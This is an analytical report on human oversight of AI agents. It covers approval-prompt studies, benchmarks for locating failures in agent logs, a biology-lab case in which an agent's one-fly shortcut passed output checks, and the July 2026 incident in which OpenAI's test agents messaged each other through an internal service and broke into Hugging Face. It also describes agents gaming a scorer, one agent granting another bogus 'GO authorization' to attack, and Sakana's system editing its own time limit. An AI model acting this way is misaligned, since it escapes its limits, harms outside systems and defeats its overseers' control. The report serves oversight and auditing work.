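Developers who carefully review an agent's code may not review its actions as carefully. Among the developers who told Wu and colleagues that they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% also said they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. An action can do harm without leaving a trace in the finished code, for example if the agent reads a file of passwords and sends it somewhere.

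Awareness of the danger did not help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which may affect both how many incidents they hear about and how many requests they approve. The figures are self-reported and come from a sample that does not represent developers in general. They still suggest that a warning in a manual would change little, even though it might satisfy a legal duty to make overseers aware of automation bias.

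### Experiments in which people did better

People can do much better than 13.6%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people who did not work in the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, appointments and a trip to the airport. The analysis covered 113 participants in three groups. Yan had no corporate or institutional sponsor and preregistered the hypotheses and main analyses.

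The assistant took 18 actions, of which 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. For example, it tried to buy a $25 airport lounge pass, read private messages and permanently delete an old timesheet. One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the request and allowed 94.1% of those the task required. Reviewing the whole day's actions took them a little over two minutes, or about eight seconds per decision.

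So these people quickly told the two kinds of action apart. Their responses also varied widely between actions, which the average doesn't show. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which many people would probably consider helpful. Excluding that call, the group blocked about 68% of the overreach.

Several differences between the studies probably explain why Yan's result differs from Anthropic's. Yan's prompts described each action in everyday language, including the amount of money or the recipient. The session was too short for participants to tire much. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so participants often saw something worth refusing, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. The tasks also set different standards. Buying $12 of travel insurance without being asked is presumptuous, but a participant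 who allows it may want the insurance. Because the studies differ in all these ways at once, comparing them cannot show which difference matters most.

Yan also tested two ways of asking less often, and neither improved people's decisions. In one group, a model let 8 harmless actions through and passed the other 10 to the user, including all 7 cases of overreach. These participants blocked 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than the group that answered all 18 prompts. The session was short, so participants may have had little fatigue for fewer prompts to relieve.

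In the other group, participants first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. They approved about 67% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40% in the group without rules. After statistical adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel that the matter was under control. Yan added some participants to this group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is a little weaker than a fully randomised one.

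### Confidence, feedback and visible failures

People have trouble deciding whether to approve finished work, not just single actions. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with a coding agent to help. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it failed the automatic checks, with a comment that pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The instructions had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

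Participants found and fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects with usable results. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed the defect, so a company cannot rely on reviewers to say when they are unsure. Time spent was a better indicator of whether they had caught the defect. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

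After three tasks, the participants saw how their solutions had performed. In the second half they fixed 51% of the hidden defects, up from 28% in the first. Practice may account for some of the improvement, since there was no control group without feedback. But the result suggests that people can improve when they learn what they missed, which ordinary approval systems rarely show them.

A visible failure seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. If the effect is real, one task with correct code is enough to restore misplaced trust. However, the numbers are very small, and across the whole experiment participants did no better after a visible failure than before one.

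In the experiment, beginners in Python fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, so supervision should get worse if agents erode people's programming ability. But participants with more experience of agents did no better or worse than the rest, so Dissanayake and colleagues found no sign that such erosion had already happened in their small sample.

Helping people find an agent's errors faster can also make them overconfident. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies at Microsoft Research, each with 12 participants, on an agent that uses a web browser. In one task, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had failed to find the price for a child and estimated it, and only half of those participants noticed.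 In a later study, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The team then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

### Where to spend people's attention

People sometimes stop an agent from doing real damage. One software maintainer, for example, caught a malicious change that an agent had submitted. The evidence favours saving people's attention for cases like this. They already try to do so: in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

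Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi list many ways to help reviewers. An organisation could have reviewers write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, group related actions into one reviewable batch, or rotate people between supervising agents and doing the work themselves. It could also plant known errors to test whether reviewers catch them. It would then be running a version of the August experiment with its own staff and kind of work, and the results could serve as the feedback that seemed to help in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues.

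Planted errors and timing data are a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could use them to judge employees rather than to evaluate the checkpoint. People may also dislike tools that make them think harder. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi acknowledge both problems.

What reviewers look at may matter as much as how often agents ask for their approval. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspect a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code were less likely to report approving destructive commands or changes to live systems without close review. Careful developers may be more likely to do both the inspection and the close review, so the survey cannot show that the first leads to the second.

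Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live infrastructure, despite reporting a detection rate of 13.6%. The testers in the August experiment were answering routine prompts on a project that was not theirs. An engineer who knows the system, expects a risky change and has ten minutes to examine it might do far better, but the experiment did not test that kind of review.

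## Reconstructing a task from its logs: tests and fieldwork

Someone who misses a bad step when an agent proposes it may still find it in the logs afterwards. Since 2025, researchers have tested how well language models, and occasionally people, can locate where a failed task went wrong. Fieldwork in a biology laboratory adds a case where the task had apparently succeeded.

### Early tests: Who&When and TRAIL

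Who&When, a set of test cases released in 2025, contains 184 failed tasks from systems in which several agents work together. For each failure, human annotators recorded which agent was responsible and at which step it made the decisive mistake. Language models then tried to identify the same agent and step from the logs, which researchers call failure attribution. In the first tests, the best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. *AgenTracer*, a follow-up project, reported that the leading reasoning models of the time were generally less than 10% accurate.

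*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) set a broader task, in which a model had to find the errors in an agent's trace and identify the type of each one. The paper used 148 traces from agents that researched questions on the web or fixed software. Four people with debugging experience marked 841 errors in them, ranging from failed connections to forgotten instructions. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% on location and type together. It did much better on location alone, with 55% on the research traces and 24% on the software traces, so it often found an error but got its type wrong.

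These models are now several generations old. The traces were also partly artificial, because Deshpande and colleagues gave the software agent extra rules, such as limits on output length, to provoke mistakes. Formatting errors and ignored instructions made up 42% of all errors, and many of those did little harm.

### Naming the agent and naming the step

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains why models usually score higher at identifying the agent responsible for a failure than at identifying the step that caused it. An agent may act many times in one run, so a model that picks the wrong step can still get credit for the right agent if the same agent took both that step and the one that caused the failure.

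Knowing which agent was responsible at least narrows the search for a developer with five agents, but it would not help with invoice 1182, where a single agent took every step. The company needs to know that the trouble began when the agent replaced the account number.

Even that answer depends on what counts as the decisive step. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, which may come later than the first visible mistake. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through two steps later, the paper assigns the failure to the checker, because the system could still have recovered until then.

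Under this rule, the decisive step for invoice 1182 depends on the manager's duties. If the manager was supposed to check account numbers, the decisive step was the approval. If not, it was the agent's change to the supplier record. The trace does not contain the manager's job description, so it is not enough on its own to identify the step.

Experts also disagree about which component and step were responsible for a failure. When Chen and colleagues had specialists label 220 failures independently, the specialists' agreement was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes much of the poor performance in earlier tests to the design of the benchmarks. It offers 289 failures with labels from several experts, so that a model can get credit for an answer that one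 competent reader would defend even if another would not.

Some of the original labels look wrong for a simpler reason. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that 26 of the 58 Who&When runs from hand-built agent teams had ended in the same crash. The model provider's content filter rejected a request from the agent in charge, and the script running the experiment then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written. For 25 of these runs, the labels attribute the failure to the agent in charge in 4 cases and to another agent in 21. An attribution method could therefore score well by attributing to an agent an error that came from the surrounding software. A company could make the same mistake with its own logs if it assumes that every failure is an agent's fault.

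### Planted errors and natural failures

*Who&When Pro*, a larger successor published in 2026, avoids doubtful labels by planting the errors. The researchers replay a successful run exactly up to a chosen point, then introduce a mistake that makes the task fail, so they already know where the mistake is. The set contains 12,326 failed runs.

The highest score on these planted errors comes from a method that does not use a language model to read the trace. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, turn each step into a long list of numbers, φ, that represents the words and word fragments in it. The program then calculates a score for the step,

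ρ = w · φ

where w is a list of weights, one for each word or fragment. To set the weights, the program compares the known faulty step in each training run with the other steps of the same run, and adjusts w so that the faulty one scores higher. On a new trace it picks the step with the highest score. The whole diagnosis takes about nine milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

Duan and colleagues tested the method on planted errors and on two collections of natural failures, meaning mistakes that agents made by themselves.

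| Test set | Type of failure | Failed runs | Average steps per run | Random choice | RecordRoute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro | Planted | 6,257 | 6 | 31% | 88.5% |
| CatchBench | Natural | 126 | 9 | 12% | 37.5% |
| TraceElephant | Natural | 218 | 27 | 9% | 27.1% |

The Who&When Pro figures give equal weight to each type of agent software. If every run counts equally instead, RecordRoute's rate of finding the exact step is 90.9%.

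Length cannot explain most of the drop. Longer traces are harder, but CatchBench runs have only about three more steps than those in Who&When Pro. Another possible cause is the training data, which included thousands of planted failures but at most a couple of hundred natural ones. Planted errors may also look different from real ones. When Duan and colleagues masked the content words in the traces, the program still found 86.75% of the planted errors, which suggests that the form of those steps helped the program find them.

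The method also transfers poorly to unfamiliar software. Duan and colleagues tested it on each of eight agent frameworks (toolkits for building agents) after training it without any runs from that framework. It found the exact step in 49.0% of runs, slightly below the 49.4% that always choosing the last step would have achieved. A company with an in-house agent would probably have to collect and label its own failures before using the method.

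The language models that researchers have tried do about as well on natural failures. On Chen and colleagues' TraceElephant set, their best method for reading a trace found the right step in 30.3% of cases when given the correct answer to the task, and in 26.1% without it. In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a method that first filters out irrelevant steps found the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the right step in 50.0%. Most of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The strongest models of late 2026 may do considerably better. Until someone tests them on natural failures, the low scores are a poor guide to what an auditor with a current model could achieve.

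An exact match is also more than most reviewers need. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports that its method came within five steps of the critical error in 72.8% of cases. In a 90-step log, that would narrow the search to 11 steps. In the other 27.2% of cases, the method would point the reviewer to the wrong part of the log, and the reviewer may take a long time to abandon a confident suggestion.

### What the trace has to contain

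The logs in Who&When contain what each agent produced but not what it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the dataset's cases, a developer could not reliably find the cause of the failure from the log alone.

They measured the effect by removing information from their own, fuller traces. The same method read each version:

| Contents of the trace | Right agent | Right step |
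|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Without the system's description and settings | 57% | 23% |
| Without the inputs to each step | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

Inputs matter most for finding the step where a task went wrong. An agent that books the wrong date may have misread a correct instruction or followed an incorrect one, and its output is the same either way. The same problem arose with the hiring agent that rejected an applicant over a forklift licence, because the company's log did not contain the job description the agent had read.

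Chen and colleagues also let the method rerun the agents from a suspicious step to see whether a different choice would have prevented the failure. Step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%. Rerunning a step that made a payment or deleted a file requires a safe copy of the company's systems as they were at the time, which few companies are likely to keep.

Real logs are often messier than the ones in these tests. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) examined 2,790 runs by research agents and found at least one error in 1,890 of them (67.7%). It selected 1,000 of those for its benchmark, after a review meant to exclude runs with missing records, incomplete tool outputs or errors that nobody could verify. Excluding such runs is sensible for a test, which needs clear answers, but an auditor has to work with them too.

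### Ninety messages for one trivia question

In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) studied Magentic-One, a team of five agents. One plans and directs the work, one writes code, one runs it, one reads files and one browses the web. The researchers asked the team which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The correct answer is Honolulu and Braintree, Massachusetts.

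The agents exchanged 90 messages about the first question and answered it incorrectly. The log of their messages was 7,230 words long, about half an hour's reading at an ordinary pace. They also answered a second question, about a baseball player's statistics, incorrectly after 71 messages totaling 6,368 words.

Epperson and colleagues gave both logs to six people who had experience with language models, and told them the correct answers. Each person had 15 minutes per log and typically read for about 10 minutes before trying any changes. Together they identified four main errors in the baseball task. For example, the browsing agent misread a table, the directing agent gave it vague instructions, and the team tended to fall back on a famous player instead of finding the right one. So people can diagnose a log of this size, though they may find several causes instead of one decisive step.

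Correcting the work was harder. Eight other participants received the list of errors and a tool that let them rewind the agents to an earlier message, edit it and continue from there. In half an hour, two of the eight got the agents to the exact right answer. The samples are tiny. Participants valued rewinding because it let them test a guess about the cause of an error, which a static log does not allow.

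These logs are shorter than the traces in TRAIL. Its software traces averaged more than 600,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and its longest research trace had about 7.5 million. Three of the eight models that Deshpande and colleagues tested could not take the software traces as input. Human annotators needed 30 to 40 minutes per trace. At that rate, four hundred tasks would take one person 200 to 270 hours.

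Many business tasks are much smaller. A reviewer could read the five steps of invoice 1182 in a few minutes, and a company can make each task easier to check by splitting its work into short tasks with separate traces. Long, open-ended jobs are the hardest to check, and approving each step is also least practical for them.

### Gaps in access logs

A reviewer can check a trace against the access logs of the systems the agent used. Those logs have two common gaps of their own.

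A log can record an agent's action under the wrong name. Many agents use the account of the person who started them, or an account shared by several programs. If the invoice agent had used a clerk's login, the supplier database would show that the clerk changed the bank details. An investigator would then question someone who may never have seen the email.

A dispute between Amazon and Perplexity partly concerns this problem. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, shopped in customers' accounts while presenting itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a user has the user's permissions and need not identify itself. Whatever the law requires, a shop in that position cannot tell from the account name whether a person or an agent chose the product. Giving each agent a separate identity, as Singapore's framework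 recommends, would close this gap inside one company but would not oblige outside agents to identify themselves.

The other gap is an action that leaves no record. In August 2025 the security researcher Zack Korman reported such a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search and summarise a company's documents. Copilot normally made an entry in the audit log when it used a file, but Korman found that the entry could be missing if the user asked it to summarise a file without linking to it. An employee about to leave could have used this to read confidential documents unnoticed. According to Korman, Microsoft fixed the fault that month and chose not to notify customers.

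The fix prevents the fault in later use but cannot restore the missing entries. A company that examined its logs from before August 2025 could have concluded, wrongly, that nobody had used Copilot to read a particular file. In a log, an unrecorded action looks the same as one that never happened, so a reviewer can detect the gap only by comparing two independent records. If the agent's trace includes a file that the audit log does not, one of them is incomplete.

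### One fly for the whole group

All the benchmarks of failed runs start from a known failure, whereas in ordinary work someone first has to notice that there is something to investigate.

*The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh's July 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a case in which the usual check detected nothing. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists evaluate agents such as Claude Code and Codex on routine research tasks. The team writes a task with a known result, runs the agents, and examines their outputs, traces and logs.

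In one task, the data came from videos of fruit flies near a small light that switched on and off. The agent had to compare how fast the flies moved with the light on and off. The laboratory's accepted method is to calculate an average for each fly, then average those values across the group.

The agent produced a tidy file, and its figures fell within the permitted margin of error. When the team reviewed how the agent had reached them, it found that the agent had used one fly with plenty of data to represent all the others, instead of doing the calculation for each fly. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong."

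Suppose five flies move at 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 millimetres per second, an average of 10. An agent that looks only at the fly with the most data also gets 10 if that is the third fly, but gets 14, which is 40% too high, if it is the fifth. The shortcut also hides how much the flies differ, which a biologist needs to know to judge whether the light had any effect.

The case is good evidence for keeping detailed records, because the agent's work passed the output check but a review of its procedure revealed the problem. A company that opened traces only after a complaint or a failure would have missed it, since this run produced neither. To find such errors, a company has to examine a sample of the runs that appear to have succeeded.

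A better output check might have worked as well. If the task had also required the agent to report the variation between flies, its use of a single fly would probably have been obvious from the result. But somebody would have had to anticipate the shortcut, as with rules about an agent's path.

The researchers who read the record needed to know how biologists analyse flies, though they did not need such foresight. Evaluating agents was also their job, whereas a busy scientist who only wanted the answer might have stopped at the tidy file. The case is a real example of Salas's point that a correct outcome can come from an improper process. But Passi and Singh studied one laboratory closely and do not report how many runs contained such errors, so the case cannot show how common they are.

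### Labels that are one frame late

Passi and Singh describe another problem from the same laboratory, which Ryo raised as a general hazard rather than a finding from a particular run. The task is to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "stance", when the leg is on the ground, or "swing", when it is in the air. Software tracks the leg's position in each video frame. The agent converts position into speed, smooths the result, and labels the leg as swinging whenever its speed exceeds a threshold. The labels make sense only while the fly is walking, so the agent must also match them with a second file that marks when it is walking.

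Some of this work may pass between Python, which numbers list items from 0, and MATLAB, which numbers them from 1. If the agent overlooks the difference, every label can move by one frame. The code runs without an error message and the graph still looks reasonable. If a leg is in the air for ten frames and the labels are one frame late, they miss the first frame and include one after the leg has landed.

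Ryo has a quick test for whether an analysis is sound. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so the lines for the two legs should rise and fall in opposite phase. This test would catch an agent that plotted the wrong body part, but not the shifted labels, because the lines can still alternate perfectly.

A full trace would probably contain the evidence, because it would include the code that transfers the data. But a reviewer who didn't know how each file numbers its frames could read that code and see nothing wrong. Comparing a few labels with the original video would be a more reliable check. In this case the reviewer needs the source material as well as the agent's steps, just as the auditor of invoice 1182 has to phone the supplier.

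### The goal-plan-execution gap

Passi and Singh call the distance between what a user asks for and what an agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". The agent turns a goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and it can go wrong at either step. It may misunderstand the goal, or depart from a sensible plan when it meets an obstacle. With the flies, the goal was clear and the result acceptable, but the agent left out a necessary step.

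They also distinguish an agent's "working" from a method. A method is a procedure that a community has agreed to trust, such as averaging each fly's data before averaging across the group. The working is whatever the agent improvised for the task. A trace can preserve the working in full, but a reviewer cannot judge it without comparing it with the method. In an accounts department, the rule about phoning suppliers serves as the method, which is a reason to store the applicable rule with the task record.

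Passi and Singh share IMDA's doubts about agents' explanations of their own actions and advise developers not to leave the audit to the agent itself.

They name four conditions for effective oversight. The manager who approved invoice 1182 had only part of one:

| Condition | What the person needs | For invoice 1182 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A realistic idea of what the agent can do and how it fails | Awareness that the agent might act on an email and edit supplier records |
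| Observation | A view of the relevant steps and assumptions | The change of account number |
| Control | The ability to limit what the agent does | A block on changes to bank details |
| Intervention | The chance to stop or correct it in time | The option to refuse the payment |

Intervention depends on the other three. The manager could have refused the payment but had no reason to. Passi and Singh found that developers of the agents they studied tend to focus on intervention, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

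Control can also fail if the agent can change the limits. When Sakana AI tested its "AI Scientist" in 2024, some experiments exceeded the time allowed. Instead of making the experiments faster, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit. A limit the agent could not edit would have held even if no one was monitoring the agent.

Passi and Singh drew their framework of four conditions from fieldwork and earlier research, but they do not test whether meeting all four leads people to catch more errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display that made people faster but not meaningfully more accurate, which is some reason not to assume that it does.

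Scientists in the laboratory debated how much of the method to specify in advance. A short prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output. A long one added intermediate steps and advice on the files. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a long prompt would "smuggle a solution" into the test, so that the agent would merely assemble what the scientists had already worked out. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, but the long one cost more to run.

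A company that wants results rather than a fair test benefits from including the solution in the agent's instructions. Detailed instructions give a reviewer something definite to compare with the trace. But an employee who has to write out every step may find it quicker to do the job without the agent.

Passi and Singh recommend that developers let users click on part of a result to see the steps that produced it. In the fly task, a user could have clicked on the average speed to see the calculation, which was based on one fly, without reading the rest of the log. They also advise organisations to secure access to incident logs before adopting an agent, and to make review part of someone's job and give that person the time, training and authority to do it. Otherwise the reviewer risks becoming what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame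 for a failure they had little power to prevent.

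## Incident investigations: what the records showed and who could use them

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had transcripts of the agents' work, tools that raised alerts, and staff on call. Some of its employees had noticed early signs of trouble in May and June. But OpenAI did not connect the break-in to its own agents until 20 July, a week after it ended.

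### What OpenAI's staff noticed, and when

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test how well a model can exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI says in its August 2026 technical report that it ran the test on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, and on a research model it never planned to release. It had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. Each agent worked in an isolated environment with no direct access to the internet.

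The agents could still fetch software packages from Artifactory, a service inside OpenAI's network. Some discovered they could also use it to leave messages for other agents, which OpenAI had not intended. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

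| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | OpenAI's report describes no response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and its message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
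| 5 July | After Artifactory stopped working late on 4 July, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of it | They took it offline, blocked the weakness and rebuilt it, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in, which had lasted from 11 to 13 July | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity inside OpenAI | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, stopped the test and contacted Hugging Face |

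The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in began. The responders traced it and learned that agents were exchanging messages, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. OpenAI's report includes the responders' advice to let the run continue, but no reason for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that the report contains none of the OpenAI employees' reasoning.

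One possible reason is that agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe software, so the alert may have looked like a sign that the test was working. To tell whether it was, the responders needed to know what the agents were allowed to do. A short statement attached to the run, such as "no internet and no contact with other agents", would have given them something to compare with the alert. OpenAI has not disclosed whether they had one.

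OpenAI's accounts differ in how much blame the company accepts. The technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary OpenAI published the same day, says they "should have". But the summary mentions the sighting in late May and not the alert of 27 June, so someone who read only the summary would not learn that responders had considered stopping the run and advised against it.

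### Shared credentials and separate teams

Many of OpenAI's research runs logged in to Artifactory with the same credential, so an access log alone could not show which agent had written a file, or for which task. A reviewer tracing one agent's actions in Artifactory would have needed other evidence, such as the agent's transcript.

OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs after the outage to keep agents from misusing the service again. Separate identities would also have made the earlier activity easier to investigate.

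The work of responding was also divided among groups, and *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) argues that each group encountered the agents as a different kind of problem. (Ranjit Singh also co-wrote the study of the biology laboratory.) A researcher who reads a transcript may notice odd behaviour within one task. A security tool registers suspicious logins, and the people who run a service notice that it has stopped working. Hugging Face saw the agents as intruders. Each view suggests its own remedy, and the obvious one for a broken service is to repair it.

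The responders on 5 July competently found the weakness, reported it to Artifactory's developer and restricted what agents could request. The leaders of the response, however, did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, even though on-call staff had traced it eight days earlier. The rebuilding also cleared the board's messages from the service, but agents set up a new board within about a day of the restart.

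METR reports that OpenAI approved the restart on 7 July. If the people who approved it knew only what the leaders of the response knew, they were in much the same position as the manager who approved "Pay invoice 1182". They could check that the service was working and that the known weakness was gone, but they had no reason to ask whether agents that had already found one way out would look for another.

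Singh compares the restart with the decisions that preceded the Challenger space shuttle disaster. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that managers had repeatedly judged a technical problem tolerable, and that each judgement made the next easier. She called this the normalization of deviance. This pattern may describe the advice of 27 June, when responders knew about the message board and let the run continue. It fits the restart less well, because the leaders apparently didn't know about the deviance and so couldn't have grown used to it. A stricter rule for stopping would help people who underestimate a warning, but those who never receive it need someone to pass it on.

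OpenAI and Hugging Face had been in contact on 17 July, but OpenAI was then asking about damage to its own data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its own investigation. The connection became clear when the companies compared these records.

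### An approval with no authority behind it

The agents' transcripts include their written reasoning, which was often frank. OpenAI quotes one agent that was considering an attack on Hugging Face's systems. It reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorization, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent wrote "GO authorization arrived!" and carried on.

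An approval log with the usual fields would look complete here, but the agent that gave the approval had no authority to give it. A reviewer would notice this only if the record showed where the approver's authority came from, which is the part of provenance that Salas puts at the start of a task.

METR ran into the same confusion when it used AI agents to analyse the transcripts. One agent suggested that an earlier analysis had overstated how worrying a deceptive action was, partly because other agents on the message board had approved it.

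Some agents declined to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and left the board. Anyone reading its transcript that day would have had an early and unusually clear warning. The records were enough to reveal the attack, but the automated monitors OpenAI used elsewhere to read agents' reasoning were not running on these tests.

### The cost of reconstructing the incident

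Three investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice, first to answer questions about the data and then to fill gaps they had pointed out. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

For the first two visits, METR had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit it received 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 distinct transcripts. The investigators also had 1.2 million entries from the board, from which they reconstructed more than 70,000 messages and files.

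Nobody could have read all the transcripts in the time available. At the pace of Deshpande and colleagues' annotators, one person would need 650 to 870 hours to read 1,300 transcripts, and many of these were several times longer than the traces in that study. METR therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which used about $400,000 in computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI provided the credits for free, and METR took no other payment.

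The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only part of this work. One analyst missed a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and METR did not notice for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, so METR warns that its account may be too charitable to the agents or make them seem more impressive than they were. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as the analysts. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but could not rule them out.

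Even so, METR thinks the investigation would have been impossible in six days without AI. A company would therefore have to pay to keep full traces of thousands of runs, to have AI read them, and to employ people who can tell when the AI is wrong.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, though under NIST's catalogue of controls an audit record should include them. The investigators had to estimate these times, and checked their method against 20 actions for which OpenAI could retrieve exact times. Most transcripts also lacked some of the agent's activity, and some were inaccurate in places.

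To find out how much was missing from the transcripts, METR randomly sampled 100 messages from the board and looked for the transcript step that had produced each one. It concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. An auditor with two independent records of the same work could use this method with very little effort.

Part of the difficulty was understanding the messages. The investigators at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent. Tallam's worry about records that outlast the people who can interpret them usually concerns the distant future, but these records were hard to interpret after only a few weeks, even with help from the company that had produced them.

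### Two readings of the same records

OpenAI and METR disagree somewhat about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In its technical report, OpenAI says they were trying to find solutions to their tasks online. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many were already sure that their tasks had no proper solution, and had found a way to produce the expected answers. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had arrived at those answers.

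The disagreement affects how much keeping solutions off the internet would help. It would remove much of the agents' motive if they were looking for published solutions, but would help less if they were trying to understand the scorer. OpenAI's summary is closer to METR's view, since it adds that reasoning about the scorer kept many agents going after they had the right answer. Better logs would not have settled the disagreement quickly, because both organisations were already working from transcripts that contained the agents' reasoning.

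METR's investigation was also limited in scope. OpenAI set the dates it covered, 26 June to 13 July. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, all about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they concealed it, whether they worked together, and whether the design of the test contributed. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of OpenAI's own investigation. The advice of 27 June falls within the dates, but METR could not assess it.

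OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the text. METR states that, apart from the redactions it points out, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. Singh argues that independent evaluators need a remit that includes the company's decisions, enough time to verify the evidence, and continued access when their findings are unwelcome.

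Outsiders can learn a lot about what 1,200 agents wrote to one another, but almost nothing about why a few people decided on 27 June to let the agents continue. I think this is the most serious gap in the public record, because that decision was probably the easiest opportunity to prevent the break-in.

### Would another alert have helped?

OpenAI's main technical response is monitoring. Before the incident, it used AI systems to read agents' written reasoning in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Singh cites this claim in an article published three weeks later, but argues that detection alone is not enough.

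The claim is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the estimate when it already knew the details of the incident and had improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour, and the next incident may look different. OpenAI also gives no figure for false alarms. If a monitor raised too many, people would soon dismiss them, as they do with approval requests.

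The 27 June alert had already given OpenAI two weeks' warning, while the new monitoring would have provided only one extra day. A further alert on 9 or 10 July might have reached different people or made the danger clearer by quoting the agents, but it might also have led to the same advice.

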